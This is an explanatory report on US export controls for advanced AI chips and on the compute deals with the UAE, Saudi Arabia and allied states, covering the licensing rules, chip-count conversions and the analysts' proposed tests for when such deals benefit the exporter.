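# When exporting AI compute to allied states helps the exporter: security terms, trust in partners, and what would happen without the deal

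## What is a compute deal, and how is it regulated?

A compute deal is an agreement under which one state (the exporter) allows large numbers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips to go into data centres in a partner state (the host state), usually on conditions. The exporter is the state whose law controls the sale, which in practice means the United States. The best-known examples are its agreements with the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia. Analysts disagree about when such a deal leaves the exporter better off. A common test has three conditions: the exporter can verify the security terms and stays in control, the partner will remain a partner, and nobody could have put the chips to use without the deal. Applying the test requires knowing what the chips are, who holds them under different kinds of deal, and which rules govern their sale.

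### Why the chips are a strategic good

Developers train an AI model by running large amounts of data through it and adjusting its numerical parameters, called model weights, until the outputs improve. Training the most capable models takes many thousands of specialised chips working together, and serving a finished model to millions of users takes even more. The official US security case for controlling exports is in the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces export rules. US agencies expected capable models to speed up military planning, support cyber attacks and mass surveillance, and help non-experts make chemical or biological weapons. Large chip clusters are much easier to regulate than model weights, because a cluster fills a building and draws as much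 power as a town, while a thief who copies the weights can send them anywhere instantly.

The same chips also have older strategic uses. A US government laboratory runs nuclear simulations on El Capitan, a supercomputer with 44,000 chips from the US company AMD, according to *How to Gauge Whether Trump’s AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries*, a 2025 commentary by Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank.

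BIS still saw reasons to allow exports. It expected foreign firms to find uses for the chips that American firms would miss, and it thought that US developers might have to build large clusters abroad to keep their lead. But it also saw a risk of diversion, the movement of chips to a place or owner that the licence does not allow, and it thought some of that risk remained even with a vetted buyer in an allied country. The argument over compute deals is largely about how to weigh these considerations.

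Very few firms can make the chips. Nvidia, a US company, designs most of them, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of Nvidia's. TSMC depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds, and on high-bandwidth memory from three suppliers, two of them South Korean. A competitor would have to reproduce this whole supply chain and spend years learning to get usable chips out of each wafer. The United States fully makes only about 10 per cent of the chips it needs, counting semiconductors of all kinds, according to a presidential document in the Federal Register (2026).

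A typical AI chip leaves a factory in Taiwan and may reach a data centre in Abu Dhabi without passing through the United States. US law still applies to it through the foreign direct product rule. Under that rule, a foreign-made item falls under US export controls if it is the direct product of certain US technology or software, or if it is made in a plant whose essential equipment is itself such a product. American companies supply the leading chip-design software and many of the machines in every advanced factory, so the rule covers nearly every leading AI chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has widened the rule several times. Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) describes one extension, issued alongside new controls on high-bandwidth memory. In January 2025, BIS changed the part of the rule covering AI chips so that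 it applied "worldwide" instead of to a list of destinations.

### Units: TPP, H100-equivalents and megawatts

US rules measure a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations it performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. The technical note to the rule, reproduced by the customs broker GOMSA (2026), gives the example of a chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Its TPP is 300 × 16 = 4,800, the threshold for the strictest controls. A chip that handles several bit lengths is rated at its highest TPP. Only "dense" operations count, so the rule excludes the figure manufacturers often advertise, which is twice as large because it assumes half the numbers are zeros. BIS also controls chips with a TPP as low as 1,600 if their TPP per square millimetre is high enough, to stop designers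 from avoiding the controls by splitting the same computing power across smaller chips.

Nvidia's H100, on sale since 2022, performs about 990 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second, for a TPP of roughly 15,800. It has become the common unit of measure in the debate, and an H100-equivalent is any quantity of chips with the computing power of one H100. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy count a GB200, from Nvidia's next generation, as about 2.5 H100-equivalents. (The ratio fits a single processor, though Nvidia also uses the name GB200 for a board with two.) A BIS rule of November 2026 set a threshold of 12 million TPP, or about 750 H100s according to a TechCrunch estimate cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

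Governments and builders tend to announce data centres in megawatts, and here the conversion is rougher. Take a site of 100 megawatts. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and the rest of the server, the network and the cooling roughly double that, so 1.4 kilowatts per chip is a fair planning figure:

100,000 kW ÷ 1.4 kW ≈ 71,000 H100s.

The same site could hold 50,000 GB200s at about 2 kilowatts each, all included, which is equivalent to 50,000 × 2.5 = 125,000 H100s. That is three-quarters more computing power for the same building and electricity bill. How much computing power the host state gets from a deal stated in megawatts therefore depends on which generation of chip is installed, and on whether the figure covers the whole site or only the computers.

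### Four forms of deal

"Selling chips to the Emirates" can describe quite different arrangements, depending on who owns the chips, who operates them and who uses their computing power.

| Form | Owner of the chips | Operator | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| US cloud company builds abroad | The US company | The US company | Its customers, local and foreign, and often the company itself |
| Local company buys | A company of the host state, often state-backed | The same company or its contractor | Whoever the local company admits |
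| Joint venture | A company that both sides own | Whichever partner the contract names | Both partners and their customers, in agreed shares |
| Renting from elsewhere | A cloud company in another country | The same cloud company | The partner's firms and agencies, over a network |

When an American cloud company builds abroad, it still owns the chips, and its own staff hold the administrator accounts. When a local company buys the chips, it takes over both ownership and administrator control. Humain, the Saudi state-backed AI company, was to buy 18,000 of Nvidia's latest chips in this way in the first phase of the Saudi arrangements. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy prefer joint ventures or American subsidiaries for large shipments, because US officials can then hold an American company responsible for what goes wrong. They concede that these arrangements have limits, since US companies see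 little of what their customers do with the chips, and a joint venture doesn't settle which country has final authority over the systems inside it. Real projects also mix forms of ownership. A local firm may own the land, the building and the power supply while an American tenant owns the chips, so it is useful to ask who owns the chips separately from who owns the building.

At one extreme, the partner only rents compute and receives no chips. Lawyers call this remote access, meaning that the customer uses chips in another country over a network. Renting gives the partner much of what it would want from its own data centre. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy expect many of the commercial benefits of AI to come from products built on cloud services located elsewhere. But renting cannot give the partner a domestic industry, or any assurance that the service will continue if relations worsen.

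For years, export law also did not cover renting compute. BIS used to advise that a provider of computing capacity ships nothing to the user and so exports nothing, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Chinese companies that could not lawfully buy the best chips could apparently rent time on them in Malaysia or Singapore. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) links this trade to the sudden rise of several South-East Asian countries among the top importers of AI chips. The November 2026 rule restricts such rentals for customers from China and other embargoed states.

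### Licences and country groups

An export licence is permission from BIS for a particular transaction. It may cover a shipment from the United States, a re-export from one foreign country to another, or a transfer to a new owner or use within one country. Licences are the main legal instrument behind compute deals because BIS can attach conditions to them and the exporting state can withhold them from buyers who need them.

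Whether an export needs a license depends mostly on lists of countries. BIS began with China in October 2022. A year later it extended the requirement to the countries in Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, including Saudi Arabia and the UAE, with exceptions for close partners. D:1 covers states of national-security concern, D:4 covers states of concern over missile technology, and D:5 covers states under a US arms embargo. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 states in D:5, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

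In November 2026 BIS extended the licence requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk of diversion, though American-owned recipients there are exempt if their suppliers report the shipments. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) puts the new total at about 45 countries. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in a D:5 state or Macau need a licence wherever they take delivery.

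When an export needs a licence, the chance of getting one depends on the review policy. BIS reviews most sales to D:5 states under a presumption of denial, which means it refuses unless the applicant makes an exceptional case. It reviews sales to the five newcomers case by case, which leaves the outcome open. Sales to the UAE have had a presumption of approval since BIS amended its country groups in July 2026. BIS can change a review policy without changing the licence requirement. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), for instance, moved certain chips for China and Macau from presumed denial to case-by-case review.

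Most treaty allies are on none of the lists. A British or Japanese company that buys Nvidia chips for a data centre at home ordinarily needs no licence, unless its parent company or its large customers come from an embargoed state. Washington can write detailed conditions into a Gulf buyer's licence, but when a close ally's company needs no licence, any terms have to come from the agreement itself.

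### The AI Diffusion Rule, 2025–2026

The United States once adopted a general policy on who could have how many chips. In January 2025, in its last week in office, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country but exempted buyers according to how much Washington trusted them.

The top tier consisted of eighteen allies, including Australia, Canada, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. Companies based there could buy chips freely once they had certified, among other things, that they would not transfer the chips to companies from outside the group or rent those companies enough computing power to train a frontier model. The existing near-ban continued for the D:5 states and Macau. All other countries, including Poland, India, Israel and the Gulf states, were in a middle tier with limits on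 the quantity of chips they could buy.

Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* gives the middle-tier figures. A buyer could import up to 1,700 H100-equivalents without a licence. For larger orders, each country's unvetted buyers shared an allocation of 50,000, which could rise to 100,000 if their government signed an agreement with Washington. A company that wanted more had to become a "validated end user" by accepting strict security requirements. It could then acquire about 320,000 H100-equivalents by 2027, which Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy judged would be roughly twelve months behind the frontier by then. That is equivalent to 128,000 GB200s, which would need a site of about 256 megawatts on the planning figure above.

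Trusted American companies were instead each allowed to place up to 7 per cent of their total computing power in any one middle-tier country. For a company with more than about 4.6 million H100-equivalents worldwide, this came to more than the 320,000 open to a foreign buyer. BIS wanted middle-tier countries to be able to train any model short of the frontier, while the largest clusters stayed in the United States and the eighteen trusted countries. Fixed limits serve that aim less well over time. BIS observed that leading developers were increasing their scale by several multiples a year, which is presumably why it set the allocations only up to 2027.

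Nvidia and AMD argued that the rule would push countries towards Chinese suppliers. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, told a Senate hearing that it had signalled to 120 nations that they could not count on American AI, and a European Commission spokesman objected that it would damage US relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them to "second-tier status", as ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* reports. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration told BIS officials not to enforce the rule. Newspapers called this a rescission, but the text stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months, and lawyers could not be sure which parts still applied.

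BIS formally rescinded the rule on 19 November 2026, having never enforced it. This removed the tiers, the allocations, the validated-buyer programme for data centres and a control on exports of model weights. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for AI chips, along with an exception for chip manufacturing. The 320,000 and 7 per cent figures no longer have legal force, but they are still a useful record of what one administration thought it could safely allow.

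### The withdrawn draft of 2026

The Trump administration had promised a replacement, and in late February 2026 the Commerce Department sent a draft to the White House office that reviews regulations. The draft's requirements depended on the size of the order. Orders of up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, the successor to the GB200, would have qualified for quick approval. Larger orders would have needed clearance from the department before the buyer could apply for a licence, and the buyer would have had to disclose its business activities and admit American inspectors to the site. At 200,000 chips or more for one operator in one country, the host government would have had to give Washington security assurances, and the operator would have had to invest in AI infrastructure in the United States.

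Even at the GB200's ratio, 200,000 of these chips equal 500,000 H100-equivalents, so the draft's heaviest conditions began well above the point at which the Diffusion Rule would have stopped a foreign buyer. But the draft also covered the eighteen allies, which the Diffusion Rule had largely exempted.

The department said it was looking to formalise the approach of its Middle East agreements, under which the Emirates reportedly had to invest a dollar in American AI infrastructure for every dollar spent at home. Applying that term to other buyers would double the capital they had to raise. Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* calculates that it would also double the cost of their chips, but that seems too strong, since the buyers would own what they had paid for in America and could earn a return on it.

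The draft disappeared from the government's tracking system in March 2026 without explanation, and a US official told Reuters that it had never got past an early stage. The November 2026 rule did not restore the country allocations or the investment terms. The number of chips for a large data centre in a partner state, and the conditions on them, still depend on the individual licence and on what the two governments have agreed.

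## What has the United States agreed with its partners?

The largest American compute deals are with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, and both date from President Trump's visit to the Gulf in May 2025. The Emirati deal began as a framework between the two governments. It produced a few licences in the autumn of 2025, and since July 2026 a standing rule has let named buyers in the UAE receive chips without a licence. Saudi buyers still need licences. Buyers in Norway and South Korea, both treaty allies, have announced larger purchases than Washington authorised for either Gulf state's own AI company in November 2025. These purchases have no published security terms specific to the chips.

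### The May 2025 framework with the Emirates

On 15 May 2025, in Abu Dhabi, the United States and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus. G42, an Emirati AI conglomerate, would build it, and American companies would operate much of its computing capacity. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the UAE's national security adviser and the brother of its president. The first part of the campus is a 1-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE, whose American partners include OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and Cisco. The cluster's first 200 megawatts were due in 2026.

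At about 2 kilowatts for each GB200, a 5-gigawatt site has room for a great many chips:

5,000,000 kW ÷ 2 kW = 2.5 million GB200s, or about 6.25 million H100-equivalents.

That is almost twenty times what the Diffusion Rule would have let one vetted foreign buyer acquire by 2027, though most of these chips were meant for American companies, which had a separate limit.

Neither government published a chip figure, but Reuters reported in May 2025 that a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies building there. This is the source of the "80/20 split" often cited in discussions of the deal. The reported rate fits the announced campus, since 500,000 chips draw about 1 gigawatt and five years of imports would fill it.

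In return, according to the White House, the UAE promised to bring its national security regulations closer to American ones, with strong protections against diversion. It also promised to invest in, build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and as powerful as those in the UAE. Later accounts describe this as a dollar-for-dollar match, which could require a quite different sum because a data centre of a given size may cost more in Texas than in Abu Dhabi. The governments have not published the text that would show which version they agreed.

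The UAE had separately pledged to spend $1.4 trillion in the United States, on much more than AI. Some Emirati money has gone into American computing. Core42, G42's cloud and computing subsidiary, secured $550 million in financing from HSBC in June 2026 and is expanding a site in New York State from 18 to 60 megawatts, according to the business newsletter EnterpriseAM. Core42 has also leased 20 megawatts in Minneapolis. After the expansion, the two sites will total 80 megawatts, less than half of Stargate UAE's first phase. MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment fund, has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. It is not publicly known which of these investments count towards the matching term.

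### The first licences, autumn 2025

The framework did not release any chips by itself, because BIS still required a licence for exports to the UAE. For several months, BIS issued none under the new arrangement. It then gave approvals only to American companies with projects in the UAE, such as Oracle. Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025) reports that Washington gave these approvals after the Emirates had agreed to reciprocal investments of an unspecified amount.

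G42 had received licences for Nvidia chips under the Biden administration, so its exclusion was a setback. A spokesperson told Semafor that the company had built its security frameworks to "meet and exceed license conditions". But because its procedures already matched industry standards, it had few improvements left to offer in the negotiations. Meanwhile, it was adding computing capacity in the United States and working with other American chipmakers, including AMD and Cerebras.

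Microsoft has been more open about quantities than either government. In November 2025 its president, Brad Smith, said that the company had built up the equivalent of 21,500 A100s in the UAE under Biden-era licences. A September 2025 licence allowed it to ship the equivalent of 60,400 more, in GB300s. The A100, the H100's predecessor, performs a little under a third as many operations per second as the H100, so these figures come to roughly 6,800 and 19,000 H100-equivalents. Smith said that Microsoft had to meet "very strict conditions" to get the approvals, but those conditions are not public.

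On 19 November 2025, during the Saudi crown prince's visit to Washington, the Commerce Department authorised the UAE's G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain each to buy chips with the computing power of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation GB300s. Both companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to *US Approves Sale Of 35,000 AI Chips To UAE’s G42, Saudis’ Humain*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit. People familiar with the wider agreements told Bloomberg that those agreements included terms against diversion to adversary nations, but declined to describe the conditions on these two sales.

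At the GB200's ratio of 2.5, each authorisation equals about 87,500 H100s and would need about 70 megawatts of power. If Commerce was counting boards with two processors each, these figures double. G42's authorisation covers roughly a third of the 100,000 chips a year that Reuters had reported as its share, and would fill between 1 and 2 per cent of the planned campus.

There is no official count of how many of these chips have reached G42 or the campus as a whole. The firmest public figure for chips in the UAE remains Microsoft's 21,500 A100-equivalents, which predates the new licences.

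### The July 2026 rule

On 10 July 2026, BIS moved the UAE into Country Group A:5 of the export rules, alongside close US allies. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), published in the Federal Register, also removed the country from group D:4 and from group D:3, which covers concerns over chemical and biological weapons.

Exporters ordinarily need no BIS licence to ship AI chips to a country in group A:5. BIS made an exception for the UAE, keeping the licence requirement for advanced chips but waiving it for a list of approved entities. Only entities on that list may use Strategic Trade Authorization (STA), a standing permission to ship many sensitive goods, including some military and space equipment, without individual licences.

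| Buyer in the UAE | Advanced AI chips | Other sensitive goods under STA | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No licence needed | Yes | None stated |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | No licence needed | Yes | None stated |
| G42 and Core42 | No licence needed | No | 6 April 2027 |
| MGX | Licence needed; BIS intends to review applications favourably | No | Not applicable |
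| Other Emirati companies | Licence needed, unless BIS adds them to the list | Only if BIS approves them | Not applicable |

The waiver applies to each shipment separately. The final recipient of the chips and every end user must be on the list, but purchasers and middlemen need not be. Government-owned corporations and agency contractors do not count as government agencies. An Emirati ministry can therefore import a server full of Nvidia chips without a licence, but the state oil company cannot.

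Other companies can apply to join the list by asking BIS for an advisory opinion. The Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. They judge each case by US security and foreign policy interests, including the applicant's record of complying with export rules. BIS can approve a company for chips, for STA goods, or for both.

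The rule does not limit how many chips an approved entity may receive. It also attaches no published security requirements to the chips, apart from the restrictions on forbidden uses and users that apply to everyone. In November 2025 BIS could write its conditions into G42's licence. For chips that G42 now buys without a licence, further conditions would have to come from the agreement between the two governments, a private undertaking, or BIS's power to change the list.

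The arrangement covers MGX in a single sentence, which states that BIS "intends to favorably review" applications involving the fund for semiconductors and servers bound for the UAE. MGX's position is weaker than G42's because MGX or its supplier still has to apply, and BIS can attach conditions. A legal commentary on Mondaq, which republishes law firms' articles, makes the same distinction.

### G42 and the 270 days

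The approval of G42 and Core42 lasts 270 days, from 10 July 2026 to 6 April 2027. In its explanation of the rule, BIS wrote that if the two fail to become "U.S. companies" by then, they will have to apply for an advisory opinion to keep their status. But under the operative note, the authorisation expires automatically on that date unless BIS gives notice otherwise. Read literally, this means that BIS would have to act to keep G42 on the list even if G42 had become a U.S. company.

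BIS did not define a "U.S. company". To count as one, G42 might have to move its headquarters to the United States, place itself under an American parent, or change its shareholders, and these changes would affect control of the chips very differently. A new headquarters might leave Sheikh Tahnoon as chairman and the same owners in place, while an American parent could give Washington a domestic company to hold responsible. June Park, a political economist at Singapore Management University's Centre for Digital Law, told EnterpriseAM in October 2026 that Abu Dhabi was more likely to try to keep its present status than to restructure the companies. She expected the ambiguity to last as long as the United States saw commercial benefit and no evidence of risk.

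### What the November 2026 rule changed for the UAE

The rule of 19 November 2026 seems to have made no practical difference to Emirati buyers, although law firms describe it as imposing a new licence requirement on the UAE, which sounds like a reversal of July. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), for example, lists the UAE among the destinations with new requirements, with an exception for transactions that involve only preapproved entities.

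The reason lies in how BIS drafted the July rule. Export law divides advanced chips into a more powerful class, ".a", which includes the H100 and the GB300, and a less powerful class, ".b". BIS wrote the Emirati licence requirement and its exceptions into the regulations only for the ".b" class, as the commentary on Mondaq points out. For ".a" chips, it relied on the worldwide licence requirement left over from the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS was not enforcing that requirement for most countries but said it would continue to enforce it for the UAE.

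In November BIS abolished that worldwide requirement and went back to requiring licences for countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, as Morrison Foerster describe. The UAE has been in none of these groups since July, so without a separate provision any Emirati company could have bought the best chips without a licence. The new requirement prevents this and, with its exception for preapproved entities, reproduces the July policy with a firmer legal basis. The summary in BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) supports this reading. It lists the five newly restricted countries, which don't include the UAE, and includes no change to the approved list or to the April 2027 date.

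The November rule added one obligation that applies to G42. It controls chips for data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, and this control is in a part of the regulations that an approved entity's status does not override. G42 can buy chips without a licence for its ordinary business, but its suppliers need one if they know that the chips are going to a data centre whose rentals to Chinese companies exceed the threshold. BIS also warned that it might downgrade the export status of countries that tolerate evasion, so the UAE could lose the favourable status it now has.

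### The stated reasons, and the conflict-of-interest concern

BIS justified the July rule mostly by the wider US relationship with the UAE, and only partly by reasons to do with chips. The United States had named the country a Major Defense Partner in September 2024. BIS cited decades of cooperation against Iran and its allied militias, and the UAE's "key role" during Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran in 2026. It also described the UAE as the largest US trading partner in the Middle East and put Emirati investment in the United States at more than $1 trillion.

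BIS called the UAE a regional leader in strategic trade controls. An American export control officer is stationed there and works with the Emirati authorities against illicit procurement networks. BIS also wrote that the access it was granting was consistent with the May 2025 framework and would not compromise the construction of data centres in the United States, but it published no analysis to support that claim. It did estimate that there would be about 50 fewer licence applications a year across all the goods affected, saving $950.

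In a Reuters report on the announcement, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, Freifeld (2026) wrote that the change would open up new revenue for American technology companies.

Critics suspect that the Trump family's financial interests were another motive. MGX invested $2 billion in Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, using USD1, a digital token that World Liberty Financial issues and backs with dollar assets. The Trump family is affiliated with World Liberty. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), a CNBC article carried by ChinaTechNews, describes the connection. The issuer can earn interest on the assets behind the token, so $2 billion in tokens would bring in about $80 million a year at 4 per cent, for as long as they stayed in circulation. An Abu Dhabi company, Aryam Investment 1, also bought 49 per cent of World Liberty in a $500 million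 transaction.

Democratic Senator Elizabeth Warren attacked the July decision and called for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about it. Other Democratic lawmakers asked whether the World Liberty purchase had influenced the chip approvals, and said before the November 2026 elections that they would investigate if their party won Congress. The White House has denied that Trump has any conflict of interest, saying his assets are in a trust managed by his children. The payments are well documented, but it has not been established whether they influenced any decision on chips.

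### Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia started on equal terms with the UAE but now has narrower access. The US and Saudi governments signed a memorandum on AI in November 2025, six months after the Emirati framework. In the same week, Humain, which belongs to the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund (the Public Investment Fund), received its authorisation for up to 35,000 GB300-equivalents. It is not clear whether the 18,000 chips that Nvidia announced for Humain in May 2025 count towards that limit.

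Humain's authorisation came with the same undisclosed security and reporting requirements as G42's. The company has publicly vowed not to buy equipment from Huawei, the Chinese technology company. During his November visit, Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman raised an earlier pledge of investment in the United States from $600 billion to nearly $1 trillion. The pledge covers many industries, and there is no published Saudi promise to match each data centre at home with one in America.

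The July 2026 rule does not mention Saudi Arabia, which remains in a country group for which exports need licences. Park described the difference to EnterpriseAM as one between a standing status and a licence that Washington can revoke for a specific product or user. Microsoft can now bring chips to its own data centres in Abu Dhabi without a licence, but it would need one for Riyadh. In November 2025, Humain and xAI announced plans for a 500-megawatt data centre in Saudi Arabia. Such a site could hold about 250,000 GB300s, seven times the number Humain is authorised to receive, so the plan depends on much larger approvals.

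Park offered several explanations for the gap. The UAE is a Major Defense Partner, a closer status that only India shares, while Saudi Arabia is a Major Non-NATO Ally. The American export officer in the UAE may also make it easier for Washington to judge the UAE's compliance, and it is unclear whether Humain has a comparable arrangement. Timing may have played a part too, though Park gave it less weight. The Emirati framework took 14 months to become a rule, and the Saudi memorandum is half a year newer. She did not think ties to China clearly separated the two countries.

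There is no official figure for chips delivered to Humain.

### Deals with treaty allies

Companies in allied countries have announced purchases on a similar or larger scale, and these look more like ordinary commerce. All three countries below were among the eighteen that the Diffusion Rule favoured.

OpenAI announced in July 2025 that it would be the first customer of a data centre near Narvik, in the far north of Norway. Nscale, a British cloud company, and Aker, a Norwegian industrial group, planned to own the site in equal shares. They aimed for 230 megawatts and 100,000 Nvidia chips by the end of 2026, almost three times as many chips as the United States authorised for G42 in November 2025. The Norwegian state did not promise investments in the United States to get the chips.

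OpenAI, Nscale and Nvidia announced Stargate UK in September 2025, with up to 8,000 chips at first and perhaps 31,000 over time. The announcement accompanied a Technology Prosperity Deal, a non-binding memorandum between the American and British governments on cooperation in AI, quantum computing and nuclear energy. In this case the promised investment went from the United States to its partner, with American companies pledging about £31 billion. OpenAI reportedly put Stargate UK on hold in April 2026, citing energy costs and regulation.

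South Korea's purchase is the largest of the three. In October 2025 Nvidia announced that it would supply more than 260,000 chips to the government and to Samsung, SK, Hyundai and Naver. These buyers would own and run the chips themselves, the arrangement that took G42 the longest to secure. South Korea also promised to invest $350 billion in the United States that autumn, but in exchange for lower tariffs.

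None of the three announcements came with published security terms specific to the chips, though the general export rules on Chinese-owned buyers and Chinese rentals still apply.

### The deals side by side

The numbers for allies are the companies' announced plans, and no licence limits them. "Not public" means terms or figures exist but the parties have not released them.

| Partner and date | Chips allowed or planned | Chips delivered | Operator | Published security terms | What the United States received |
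|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE, American companies: framework May 2025, licences autumn 2025, rule July 2026 | Reportedly 400,000 a year under the framework; no ceiling for the eight approved companies since July 2026 | Microsoft: 21,500 A100-equivalents by November 2025; others not public | Microsoft, Oracle, OpenAI and others | Microsoft's "very strict conditions" not public; general end-use rules | Emirati promise to match data centres in the United States; total not public |
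| UAE, G42: licence November 2025, rule July 2026 | Up to 35,000 GB300-equivalents; no ceiling from July 2026 to 6 April 2027 | Not public | G42 and Core42 | "Rigorous security and reporting requirements", details not public | The same matching promise; a separate $1.4 trillion spending pledge |
| Saudi Arabia, Humain: November 2025 | Up to 35,000 GB300-equivalents | Not public | Humain | The same wording as for G42, details not public; Humain's vow not to buy Huawei equipment | A general investment pledge of nearly $1 trillion |
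| Norway: July 2025 | 100,000 planned | No official figure | Joint venture of Nscale and Aker | None specific to the project | Chip sales; no state investment promise |
| United Kingdom, Stargate UK: September 2025 | 8,000 planned, perhaps 31,000 later | No official figure; reportedly on hold since April 2026 | Nscale, with OpenAI as customer | None specific to the project | A non-binding cooperation memorandum |
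| South Korea: October 2025 | More than 260,000 planned | No official figure | The government and Korean companies | None specific to the purchase | Chip sales; $350 billion of investment promised in a separate tariff deal |

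## What tests have been proposed for such deals?

Many of the terms needed to judge the Gulf deals are not public, so analysts have proposed conditions that a good deal would have to meet. Most did so within weeks of President Trump's Gulf visit in May 2025. Their tests produce different results, largely because the analysts want different things from a deal.

### Mowshowitz's conditions

The three-condition test comes from Zvi Mowshowitz, an American writer on AI. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, republished his essay with comments by its editor, Jordan Schneider. Mowshowitz argued that the deals make sense "if and only if" all of the following are true:

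- The security arrangements are robust, and the United States keeps functional control over where the computing power goes.
- The United States can trust its partners to remain friends at a reasonable price.
- Without the deal, the United States could not have bought the chips and built data centres with the electricity to run them.

Functional control is the power to decide in practice who uses the chips and for what, whoever owns them. An American company that owns a data centre in Abu Dhabi has functional control only as long as the local authorities let it choose its customers. The words "at a reasonable price" matter because a partner that hosts many chips can ask for more in return for its friendship, and Mowshowitz expected the Gulf states to do so.

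The last condition concerns what would have happened without the deal. It rests on Mowshowitz's stated assumption that the supply of advanced American chips is more or less fixed and that the big technology companies have enough money to buy all of it. If so, every chip sent to the Gulf is one fewer in America, unless it would have sat idle in America for lack of electricity. He accepts that Gulf money would matter much more if the companies were short of funds.

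Towards the end of the essay he gave a stricter list, for a deal judged only by its effect on competition with China and with the rest of American policy taken as given:

- Security is robust, the chips stay under American physical control, and the United States decides what they do and keeps enough leverage to count on its partners' friendship.
- This was essentially the best deal the United States could have got.
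- For most of the chips, American companies would have run out of money or electricity, or else China has spare advanced chips and no way to deploy them.
- The partnerships are worth more diplomatically than public information suggests.

Physical control is a harder standard to meet than functional control. A host government can always send police into the building or cut off its power, so a strict reading of the standard would rule out almost any large data centre abroad, whether in Norway or Abu Dhabi.

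A deal can be better than no deal and still fail the best-deal condition, if the exporter could have got better terms by holding out. Schneider thought this happened in the Gulf. He suggested charging three times the market price and spending some of the premium on tripling BIS's budget, or requiring the Gulf states to stop investing in Chinese technology firms. At the very least, he wrote, American cloud companies should have had an off-switch, which he was sure the Emiratis would have accepted. Mowshowitz replied that the American negotiating position might have been weaker than Schneider believed. Outsiders can't easily settle this, since they don't know the worst terms the other side would have accepted.

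Mowshowitz acknowledged that undisclosed terms might meet his conditions, but he found the administration's public case for the deals so weak that it made him more worried.

### Cowen's questions

Mowshowitz wrote his three conditions in reply to the economist Tyler Cowen, who had discussed the deals in Marginal Revolution's *The most important decision of the Trump administration?* (2025). Cowen thought that the data centres might be better on American soil but that local opposition would stop the United States from building them fast enough. Refusing the deals could then let China reach superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) first, or let some other party use the Gulf's energy.

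Cowen posed questions rather than conditions. He asked who would have de facto final control, who could shut the data centres down, and what role American companies would play. He also asked whether Saudi Arabia and the UAE would need nuclear weapons to guard such valuable sites. The question about final control matters because a contract can give an American company every right over a data centre while the host state keeps the practical power to overrule it.

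He supposed that as president he would make the deals, but he had "very little confidence in anyone's judgments here, my own included". He had answered none of his own questions, and his tentative yes depends heavily on his view that America could not build the sites at home.

### The Carnegie indicators

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy proposed four indicators that an outside observer could check: the number of chips, who gets them, the security measures, and the concessions from the other side. Their test is the only one of these that includes numbers.

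| Chips exported | Their assessment |
|---|---|
| Tens of thousands over two to three years | A manageable risk, if the main concern is to keep frontier AI development in the United States |
| More than about 400,000 H100-equivalents to Saudi or Emirati companies over two years | Puts those companies on course to build frontier-scale data centres |
| More than a million H100-equivalents to a single company by 2027 | Could be enough for the largest AI training cluster in the world |

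Even the lowest level is enough for nuclear weapons modelling or sophisticated intelligence analysis. They thought it impractical to restrict chips that tightly, because so many customers can already rent clusters of that size remotely.

If G42's reported share of 100,000 chips a year consists of GB200s, it comes to 500,000 H100-equivalents over two years, which is above the middle threshold. Its November 2025 licence, however, was in the manageable range. G42 no longer has a ceiling, so only delivery figures could show which threshold it has crossed.

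The thresholds also go out of date. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy set them when the largest known AI data centre had about 200,000 H100s and its owner, xAI, was planning for a million GB200s. They were concerned about how close a foreign company would come to the frontier, so the 400,000 figure should rise as the largest American clusters grow.

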